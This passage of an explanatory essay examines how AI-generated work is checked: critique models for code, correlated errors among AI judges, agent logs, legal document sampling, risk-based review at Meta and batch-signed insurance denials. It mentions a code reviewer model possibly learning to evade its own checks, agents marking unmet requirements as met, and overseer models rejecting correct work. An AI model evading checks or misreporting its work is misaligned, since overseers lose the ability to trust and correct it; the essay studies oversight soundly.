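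OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique beside it and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell substantially in only 6% of cases. Part of the difference may come from CriticGPT picking out the worse answers, which is useful in itself. But about three quarters of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

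### Invented problems and nitpicks

CriticGPT reported some nitpicks and some bugs that did not exist. It did both less than ordinary ChatGPT but much more than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues warn that an invented bug could lead people to make a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

Some contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's did, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing false alarms. The contractors often deleted comments but less often added any, which fits the difference between wrong and missing findings described at the start.

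OpenAI could also adjust the length of the critiques. Its search method generated 28 samples for each piece of code and chose the critique with the highest score:

score = predicted quality + length bonus × number of highlighted problems

Suppose one critique has a predicted quality of 2.0 and highlights three problems, while another has a predicted quality of 1.4 and highlights six. With a length bonus of 0.1 per problem, the shorter critique scores higher, at 2.3 to 2.0. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one scores higher, at 3.2 to 2.9. A larger bonus raises sensitivity, because a longer list is more likely to include the real bug, but it also lets in more invented problems and nitpicks.

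The usual setting produced four highlighted problems on average. McAleese and colleagues did not know whether that was the best number. Finding out was too expensive, because they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting and compare the models trained on them.

### When a finding is worth showing

OpenAI later built a reviewer for everyday use as part of Codex, its coding tool. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) explains that this reviewer can read a project's whole codebase and run the code, whereas CriticGPT saw only short extracts. In the paper's tests, this access helped a model catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms. Better information can therefore improve both sensitivity and precision, but developers still have to choose a balance between them for any given model. OpenAI favoured precision,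 reasoning that people stop using a tool that bothers them too often.

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to show findings with the highest expected value:

value = chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a finding takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm adds a loss of 20 minutes in wasted work and reduced trust. A finding with a 50% chance of being right then saves an average of 30 − 10 − 10, or 10 minutes. At 30%, the average is 18 − 10 − 14, or a loss of 6 minutes. The break-even probability is the checking time plus the loss from a false alarm, divided by the time saved by catching a bug plus the loss from a false alarm. Here that is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%.

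The break-even point changes with the seriousness of the problem. The table keeps the other two costs the same.

| Possible problem | Minutes saved if it is real | Worth showing if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failure | 600 | 4.8% |
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 37.5% |
| Spelling mistake in a note | 5 | Never |

The spelling mistake isn't worth showing, even if the reviewer is certain of it, because checking it takes more time than fixing it saves. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about comments that are correct but only about style. The rule also helps explain the flood of security reports to volunteer maintainers, since the work of checking them falls on the maintainers rather than the senders.

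The rule treats each finding separately, although adding one can reduce the attention a developer gives the others. Suppose a list contains five findings that are each 80% likely to be right. With the figures for an ordinary bug, each is worth 34 minutes. A sixth finding with a 40% chance of being right adds 2 minutes, so a reviewer following the rule would report it. But if the longer list makes the developer 2% less likely to read each of the other five, the expected loss is 3.4 minutes. The studies of medication alerts suggest that this kind of loss is real, but none of the studies covered here measured it for code comments.

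### What happens to the problems it withholds

Suppose the reviewer finds 100 possible bugs, each with a 30% chance of being real. Showing them would save 1,800 minutes but take 1,000 minutes of checking and lose 1,400 to false alarms, a net loss of 600 minutes, so under the rule the reviewer should withhold them. About 30 real bugs would then stay in the program unless something else caught them, and the developer would not know that the reviewer had found these possible bugs.

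Trębacz and colleagues describe the loss of sensitivity as modest and let users adjust the balance, with instructions anywhere from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to reporting as many as possible. A team could use the stricter setting for an experiment and the broader one for code that handles payments. It could also check a sample of the withheld findings, as a hospital could with suppressed medication alerts.

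Another option is to let a machine test doubtful findings before a person sees them. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) proposes treating an AI's suggested fix as evidence, by comparing how the original code and the fixed code behave when run. If this comparison can settle automatically whether a finding is correct, people spend less time checking, and less likely findings become worth pursuing. Some filter of this kind seems necessary, because models in the study rejected more correct code when they also had to explain their judgement and propose a fix.

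The bugs that a reviewer misses or withholds are difficult to count. In one test, OpenAI measured how many known bugs its reviewer caught with different amounts of computing. An earlier AI reviewer had reported these bugs in its comments, and people had confirmed them. The test therefore left out any kind of bug that both the earlier reviewer and the people overlooked.

Reviews of scientific papers offer some evidence about the effect of reporting more problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on 78 papers. It counted a comment as good if it was correct, significant and well supported. Sensitivity here means the share of good comments by human reviewers that the AI also made.

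| System and model | Maximum comments | Average comments | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer, GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.6 | 94% | 27% |
| CMU Paper Reviewer, GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.4 | 95% | 42% |
| CMU Paper Reviewer, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4.7 | 71% | 39% |
| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus 4.7 | No limit | 18.6 | 58% | 41% |

With GPT-5.4, raising the limit from five comments to fifteen produced many more good comments without lowering precision, so the lower limit had been excluding useful findings. Of the two systems using Claude, the one without a limit made about four times as many comments, but its sensitivity was only two percentage points higher. These are different systems, so the limit may not explain the whole difference. An AI did the scoring, although it agreed with experts about as often as they agreed with one another. The results still suggest that no single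 number of comments is right for every reviewer.

### What developers do with the comments

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Both figures are above the 37.5% break-even point in the example, but that doesn't prove every comment was worth showing. If half the comments had an 80% chance of being right and the other half had a 12% chance, the average would be 46%, but showing the second half would waste time.

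A change also does not prove that the comment was right. The lower figure for AI-written changes could mean that the reviewer is worse at checking them, or that people respond differently to comments on code they did not write. The reviewer and the coding system use the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks. They think the two figures are close enough to suggest that oversight has not weakened much, but they acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect.

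The other 64% of Codex's changes received no comment. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. A clean review can mean that the code is correct, that the reviewer missed a bug, or that it found a possible bug but did not report it. A developer who trusts a clean review may search less carefully, as with the unmarked cancers in the automation bias experiments. However, Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer accepted changes now need bug fixes later, which suggests that the reviewer helps overall.

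AI reviewers differ greatly in how much they report. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found an average of about 0.9 comments per change from Codex, 1.5 to 2.4 from GitHub's Copilot, and 4.9 to 8.1 from Amazon Q, depending on whether the same company's AI had written the code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 AI comments on GitHub and found that people had marked 72.9% of Copilot's and 54.8% of Codex's as resolved. Copilot is not necessarily more precise, because people can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. Many of Copilot's resolved comments were also about documentation, which is often easy to change, whereas nearly 89% of Codex's resolved comments concerned faulty or missing functions.

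Of 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 received a reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of these discussions and found 67 in which the developer said the AI was wrong. In 112, the AI had flagged something the developer had done on purpose, and in 114 the developer had accepted the advice without marking the comment as resolved. Developers were less likely to act on long or complex comments and more likely to act on those that included replacement code.

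Developers complain both that AI reviewers make too many comments and that they miss important issues. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, though not everyone answered every question. Among respondents, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, 53% said the comments were too wordy or complex that often, and 39% said there were too many that often. Most respondents said AI had improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their reviews, but 46% often worried that they had relied on it too much.

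Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because those with the most work were the most likely to try it. The strategy developers most often ranked as helpful was for authors to review their own changes, with or without AI, before asking someone else. Authors can then remove false alarms before a colleague sees them, and they usually know what the code is supposed to do. But Newman and colleagues also found that authors increasingly submit AI-written code they cannot explain.

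Human review of code already appears limited. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 AI-written changes in popular GitHub projects, though some people may have checked the code without leaving a comment. AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments. Bodkin and colleagues found that regular contributors to AI projects submitted a median of 183% more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. Human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes that used AI and to 46% on other changes. Very roughly, people are writing as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code.

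### More explanation can cause more false alarms

An AI system often supplies a trace, which is its account of the steps it took. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a detailed trace made some AI overseers less trusting, contrary to what one might expect. The researchers asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, such as price, food and service. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same and varied the trace, from none to a long one in which the system claimed to have double-checked everything.

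The overseers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations with every kind of trace. But three of them also rejected many more correct recommendations when the trace was detailed.

| Model | False alarms, no trace | False alarms, longest trace | Longest trace, with reviews labelled by restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-next-80b | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27b | 37% | 58% | 30% |

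Two Claude models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. A longer trace contains more claims to verify, and the susceptible models sometimes rejected a recommendation because no review confirmed that it met a requirement. In about 60% of the false alarms without labels, the overseer also objected that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding labels removed that complaint, but false alarms still rose with longer traces in the three susceptible models.

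Chen and colleagues calculate that, for 1,000 recommendations of which half are wrong, a detailed trace prevents seven missed errors across the five models but adds 105 false alarms. The trace is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. People would have to deal with those false alarms, although the overseer was supposed to save them work.

The models' own confidence would not always help identify false alarms. Qwen reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. OpenAI's rule depends on a believable chance that a finding is right, so it would not filter out such a model's false alarms. Chen's results come from 19 simple tasks with visible errors, so they don't show whether a persuasive trace could hide a less visible error. Newer models may also behave differently.

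### Logs that people can check

People reading an agent's log tend to accept wrong results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows each step in text and screenshots. In the first study, 12 people used it for several tasks. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's price that it could not find. Only three people noticed, and none of them then found the right answer. Participants described the logs as wordy and repetitive.

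The researchers next tried three kinds of summary with 12 people. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the steps had seemed reasonable, but a sensible plan is poor evidence that the agent carried it out correctly. The tasks differed between designs, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

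For the third study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the full log. The display also distinguished requirements the agent had failed to meet from those it could not confirm. Twelve new participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this design and 35 of 48 with the ordinary log. They also found errors faster, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the ordinary log.

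Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have contributed to this false confidence. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met would still get one. Listing assumptions seems more promising, because it shows the reviewer where the agent made a choice, such as assuming that the family did not live in Washington state. But the list cannot include an assumption that nobody has identified. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete.

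Outside experiments, people may not read the logs at all. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) report interviews with 17 developers, who rarely watched their coding agents work. When reviewing the results, they treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when the code was unfamiliar. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed.

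### Why a second AI is not an independent check

Agreement between two reviewers is strong evidence only if they would not make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues compared human and AI reviewers on 82 scientific papers, for which 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms. Two criticisms counted as overlapping if they made the same point about the same part of the paper. Of the pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers, 21.0% overlapped, compared with 3.1% of the pairs from two human reviewers.

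Two reviewers can find the same real problem, so overlap between AI reviewers doesn't show that they were wrong. Between 82% and 86% of the AI criticisms were correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But a second AI adds fewer new points than another person would. One AI reviewer made about 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made. Three AI reviewers that each found 27% independently would together find 61%, but these three found 46%. Some of this shortfall would occur with any reviewers, because some problems are easier to spot than others.

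Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured shared mistakes directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and calculated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives nearly the same answer. By this formula, n judges with an average error correlation of r are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones, which here is 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5. As n grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ r, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

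Choosing better models or a different supplier may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found strong dependence between leading models from different companies. Using a different kind of system may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models tended to make the same errors.

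A second AI reviewer can still be useful, even if it makes some of the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs. If their errors were independent, 9% of bugs would get past both. With a correlation of 0.21, about 13% would, and if they always missed the same bugs, 30% would. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how often judges make the same mistakes. For code review, a team could do this by planting bugs and counting how many both reviewers miss.

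## Document review in lawsuits: checking a sample instead of every item

In lawsuits with too many documents to read, lawyers estimate how many relevant documents a search missed by reading a random sample of what it discarded. They don't need to plant any documents to do this. In the United States, each side must hand over the documents that the other side requests and that bear on the dispute, a process called discovery. One company's files can run to hundreds of thousands of documents.

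Software marks each document as relevant or not, and each of these findings can be wrong. If it marks an irrelevant document as relevant, the other side wastes time reading it and may see something private. Missing a relevant document is usually worse, because the other side never sees it.

*When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) explains the older method, which lawyers call technology-assisted review. Lawyers first mark a set of documents themselves. The software learns from their decisions and ranks the rest, and people read the highest-ranked documents. In one version, the software updates its ranking as the reviewers work, and they stop when they find too few relevant documents to justify continuing. Generative AI doesn't need marked examples. A lawyer describes in writing what counts as relevant, and the AI gives a verdict on each document with its reasons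 and the passages it relied on.

### Sampling the discarded pile

Suppose a company collects 100,000 documents and its software marks 20,000 as relevant. A lawyer reads a random sample of the 20,000 and judges 80% of the sample relevant, so precision is about 80% and the software has found about 16,000 relevant documents. The lawyer then reads a random sample of 1,500 from the 80,000 documents the software discarded and finds nine relevant ones. At that rate, 0.6%, about 480 of the 80,000 would be relevant. The software has therefore found about 16,000 of 16,480 relevant documents, a sensitivity of about 97%.

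Lawyers call this an elusion test, and the 0.6% is the elusion rate. Another sample of 1,500 might have contained 6 or 13 relevant documents, so the table also gives the 95% confidence interval.

| | Elusion rate | Relevant documents missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.27% | about 220 | 99% |
| Estimate | 0.60% | about 480 | 97% |
| Upper limit | 1.14% | about 910 | 95% |

These figures treat the 80% precision as exact, although it also comes from a sample.

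The size of the discarded pile hardly affects how many documents the lawyer has to read to estimate the elusion rate. A sample of 1,500 would work about as well for eight million documents as for 80,000. But an elusion rate of 0.6% would mean 48,000 missed documents in a pile of eight million, so a large case may call for a lower rate and a larger sample.

A low elusion rate doesn't prove the search worked. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 documents are relevant, software that discards everything has an elusion rate of 2% and a sensitivity of zero. The lawyer always has to compare the number missed with the number found.

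If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. A reviewer who checks 300 random findings and sees no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites a 1983 article on it by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

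Confirming that an error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error. The worker in the example from Lijo stops checking once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective. To confirm that the rate is that low, the worker would first have to check 352 drafts and find no defects.

### Software against manual review

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) challenged the belief that reading every document is the best method. It used results from a 2009 exercise in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron for a mock lawsuit. Two teams used software to handle five requests, and their members read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection for each. On average, they found 76.7% of the relevant documents, and 84.7% of the documents they selected were relevant.

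JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case* reports that the manual reviewers, who were law students and professional document reviewers, missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. They found about the same share of relevant documents as the software teams, but a far smaller share of the documents they marked relevant actually were. Only 4% of the documents they missed were of debatable relevance, so most of the misses were clear mistakes.

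Cormack helped run one of the two teams, the University of Waterloo's, which produced four of the five results. Its members also looked at every document they handed over, though they spent an average of only three seconds on each of about 50,000 documents. The study is therefore good evidence for letting software choose which documents people read, but not for removing people from the review.

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave compared a generative AI tool, aiR, with a team of 24 people using older review software. Relativity sells both tools and published Keeling's account of the study, *Results Are In*, on its blog. Both reviews covered about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, aiR found 88% of the relevant documents and the team found 64%.

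Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the comparison was unfair because junior reviewers could reject what the older software selected, but nobody could reject what the AI selected. The table shows each tool's sensitivity under the same conditions.

| | aiR | Older software |
|---|---|---|
| Junior reviewers can reject documents | 59.5% | 64% |
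| Nobody can reject documents | 88% | 97.2% |

The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the older software had by then selected 34,409 documents, three quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman also have a stake in the result. They report that a method they developed about ten years ago, trained on 2,000 of the junior reviewers' decisions, did about as well as the AI.

The junior reviewers lowered sensitivity because they disagreed with the senior lawyer whose judgement served as the standard. They rejected 34% of the documents the senior lawyer considered relevant, and the senior lawyer rejected 61% of those they considered relevant. Such disagreement is normal. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, two professionals agreed on only 16% to 35% of the documents that at least one of them marked relevant. Even when one expert judged the same documents twice, the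 overlap was only 60% to 81%. A sensitivity of 88% therefore means that the review found 88% of the documents one particular lawyer would have chosen.

### What courts have accepted

Judge Andrew Peck first approved technology-assisted review in 2012, in Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe. In *Selected Court Citations*, Grossman and Cormack quote his view that a review method should achieve higher recall and precision than the alternative, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. By 2015, according to Berman and colleagues, a New York court considered it settled law that a party could choose to use such software.

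Courts have not set a general pass mark, but a price-fixing case about chicken has an unusually detailed test. The order by Judge Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, applied to manual review as well as software. When a party used software, it had to draw three random samples:

- 500 documents that the review had marked relevant
- 500 that human reviewers had rejected
- 2,000 that the software had excluded without anyone reading them

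A lawyer who knew the case then judged all 3,000 documents in one mixed set, without knowing which pile each one came from or what anyone had decided about it. This prevented the lawyer from simply confirming earlier decisions. The other side received the results and copies of any relevant documents the review had missed, except legally privileged ones.

Under the order, an estimated sensitivity of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove that the review was adequate. The parties also had to consider what the missed documents contained. A review that misses only 5% of the relevant documents may be inadequate if they include the only record of a price-fixing meeting. Missing 25% may be acceptable if those documents are duplicates.

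### Validating generative AI in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on LinkedIn's use of the AI tool Relativity aiR in Schulte v. LinkedIn. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* explains that the AI made the final relevance decisions on 204,444 documents, while people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs did not object to this process, but they wanted the elusion estimates, the error rates and the number of human reviewers. Beeler denied the request because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had handed over.

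Peck, now at the law firm DLA Piper, and a colleague called this the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. DLA Piper (2026) still recommends measuring elusion, precision and recall. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it puts the requesting side in a difficult position. Only the side that holds the discarded documents can sample them, and the requesting side must point to a gap before it can see the results.

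A week later, the parties in James v. Cerebras Systems agreed to much more disclosure. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), a party that uses AI must disclose the instructions it gives the AI and report any change within three business days. It must also sample the discarded documents with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, which requires up to about 2,400 documents by the standard formula. The parties expect the elusion rate to be at most 3%. Kelly Twigger, a lawyer who discussed the agreement on the podcast *Meet and Confer*, said she would never have agreed to it.

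The 3% limit is less strict than it sounds. In the example with 80,000 discarded documents, it would allow 2,400 missed documents and a sensitivity of 87%. In a collection where only 2% of documents are relevant, software that found none of them would pass.

Other courts have allowed the opposing side to see samples. Berman and colleagues report that in July 2026 a court ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked as not relevant. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes a 2025 case in which Uber could audit samples of the plaintiffs' decisions about their own social media posts. In Britain, the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined in December 2025 to require or forbid AI review in a case against Meta. It accepted AI as a supplement to human review, with rigorous checks, which is a smaller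 role than LinkedIn's AI had.

Researchers use similar checks outside law. For *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, AI models decided which studies to include. An engineer who could not see the AI's decisions then judged a random sample of 322 records and included 53. The AI had excluded two of those 53, or 3.8%. With so few relevant records in the sample, the true share it wrongly excluded could be as high as 13%.

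### What a sample cannot show

A sample gives an error rate for the whole set but doesn't show which unread items are wrong. That may be enough in a lawsuit, where the law requires a reasonable search rather than a perfect one, but a patient needs to know whether their own X-ray finding is right. A hospital could still estimate how often its software misses something by using an elusion test, in which experts read a random sample of the X-rays on which the software reported nothing.

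A sample is also likely to miss rare, serious errors. If one crucial document is among the 80,000 discarded, a sample of 1,500 has a 1.9% chance of including it. With ten such documents, the chance of finding at least one is 17%, and raising that chance to 95% would require reading about 20,700 documents. An elusion rate also counts every relevant document equally, whether it is a memo that would decide the case or a lunch invitation.

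The sample must be drawn at random from the whole collection. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow its files before the AI saw them, so a sample of the documents the AI discarded can't reveal anything the search strings had already removed. The order in the chicken case explicitly assumed that the collection was already complete.

Finally, the estimate depends on the person who judges the sample. In the example, the lawyer found nine relevant documents among 1,500. If the lawyer wrongly marked 0.5% of irrelevant documents as relevant, seven or eight of those nine would be errors. If the lawyer instead overlooked a third of the relevant documents, the sample would contain about 14, and the true number missed would be about 720 instead of 480. A larger sample doesn't correct either kind of error.

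### Choosing what to check by risk

A reviewer who checks a random sample mostly checks items that are probably correct. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 100 of 1,000 findings. The findings include 100 risky ones with an error rate of 20%, and the other 900 have an error rate of 1%, so there are 29 errors in all. If the reviewer recognises every error they look at, they will catch about three by checking a random sample and 20 by checking only the risky findings.

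A reviewer who checks only the risky findings will not notice if the error rate among the others rises from 1% to 5%. One compromise is to check 80 risky findings and 20 random others from each list, which catches about 16 errors per list. After 15 lists, the reviewer would have 300 random checks, enough for a useful estimate of the error rate in the supposedly safe group.

Meta uses risk to decide which code changes people need to review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the average change written by a developer grew by 105.9% in a year and that each developer submitted 51% more of them, or about three times as much code in total. Meta's system, RADAR, puts most AI-written changes through three checks:

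1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that falls under financial reporting law, and sources of changes without a good safety record.
2. A model scores how risky the change is. Depending on the source, only the safest 20% or 50% of changes typically continue.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code and rejects it if it sees any sign of risk.

A change that passes all three checks goes into Meta's code after a delay, during which a person can still stop it. A change that fails any of them goes to a human reviewer. The standard limit is stricter for changes written by people, of which only the safest 5% qualify.

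RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. Developers reversed changes reviewed by RADAR a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused serious incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, which would probably cause fewer problems whoever reviewed them, so these rates don't show that it reviews code better than people do. Meta also relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, but the paper combines the results from before and after in each rate, which could hide an increase under the looser limit. The paper also reports that the median time to complete a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

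Reversals and incidents also leave out any problems that nobody noticed. Meta could run the equivalent of an elusion test by giving reviewers a random sample of the changes RADAR had approved, mixed with ordinary changes so that the reviewers didn't know which were which.

Risk-based checking also depends on how the system calculates its scores. In *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services*, Yorke (2026) used eight versions of the same AI setup to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into policy topics. Accuracy was similar in all eight, from 68.2% to 70.3%. But a rule that sent every answer scored below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of answers with one version and 41.0% with another. Some of this difference may be due to how Yorke extracted the scores, because in some versions the score could have been taken before the AI gave its final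 answer. An organisation that adopted the rule without testing it could easily make the same mistake.

Checking only the answers on which the versions disagreed would not have solved the problem either, because on 191 questions all eight versions gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one.

### Auditing whether researchers understand their work

Bodkin and colleagues apply sampling to AI research in their October 2026 proposal for comprehension audits, the tests of understanding mentioned at the start. The auditors might select an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a company trains its models, and AI agents may have done nearly all the work on it.

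The auditors first study the work themselves, then question the responsible team in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, arranged at short notice so that nobody has time to catch up. The team must show a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process, but doesn't have to explain things that nobody in the industry understands, such as the root causes of a model's behaviour. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has corrected the problem. Repeated failures can lead the company to withdraw earlier releases.

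If a share f of the work would fail an audit, n random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed.

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits per quarter would therefore almost certainly find at least one failure at a company where 25% of the work would fail, but they would miss most of the failures. If the company had produced 200 pieces, 50 would fail, and the auditors would find about four. The proposal relies on auditors looking more closely at the rest of the work whenever they find a failure. If only 1% of the work would fail, a 99% chance of finding a failure would take 459 audits, far too many for meetings of this length.

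Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing some audits at random and others by importance or warning signs, such as a lack of human review. They expect the possibility of an audit to make researchers check AI work more carefully, and cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable did so. Nobody has yet tested the audits at an AI company. The audits also depend on the auditors' judgement, and two auditors could disagree about what counts as adequate understanding, much as lawyers disagree about relevance.

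### How reviewers respond to an error rate

Reviewers may check less if their organisation tells them its estimated error rate. Lijo tested this in October 2026 in a simulation with language models as the reviewers. Each one reviewed a brief containing nine financial figures and could look up any of them in the original accounts. Its instructions set the time lost at three minutes per lookup and ten hours per missed error. Checking all nine figures was therefore worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

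When Lijo told the reviewers the true error rate, 96% of them checked either every figure or none. At an error rate of 2%, three quarters checked none. At 5%, just over half checked every figure, and at 10% or more all of them did. Checking only some of the figures can still catch errors. In a separate test, one lookup caught about a third of the errors and three lookups caught about half.

Reviewers checked far less and missed more errors when Lijo told them the error rate was 3% instead of the true 30%. They corrected every wrong figure they looked up, so the false rate made them check less but did not reduce their ability to recognise an error. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. Of the 40 reviewers who received it, 26 described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

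People might respond more gradually, or not do the calculation at all. But if they respond in a similar way, an outdated error rate could be dangerous. A team that measured a 1% error rate last year might check very little this year, even if a new version of the system makes far more mistakes.

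## Insurance denials signed in batches, and laws that require human review

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each one.

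### How PxDx worked

The name is short for "procedure to diagnosis". More than a decade ago, a team at Cigna under Alan Muney made a list of tests and procedures, with the illnesses for which the company would accept each one. When a claim arrived for a test the patient had already had, the software compared the procedure with the diagnosis. Cigna says a claim with a correct diagnosis code could be approved automatically. The software sent mismatches to medical directors, doctors employed by Cigna, who signed the refusals electronically in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

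PxDx was a rule-based program that applied a list written by people and did not learn from data. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was even an "algorithm". Unlike an X-ray, which can have many findings about one patient, each batch covered many patients and contained the same single finding for each, that a test was not medically necessary.

The system made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small claims. According to former executives, an ordinary refusal cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim before a medical director reviewed it, so Cigna often paid instead. In 2014, the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would refuse over 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the change would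 save money only if the directors didn't do one.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said nobody lost care, because the patients had already been treated. Muney defended the system on grounds of cost, saying that reviewing each refusal by hand would require many more doctors. He also said the list only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

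### What the signatures establish

A doctor's signature on an insurance denial shows who authorised it, but not whether the doctor would have stopped it if it were wrong. That depends on whether the doctor has the time, evidence and competence to judge the claim, and the authority and incentive to refuse to sign.

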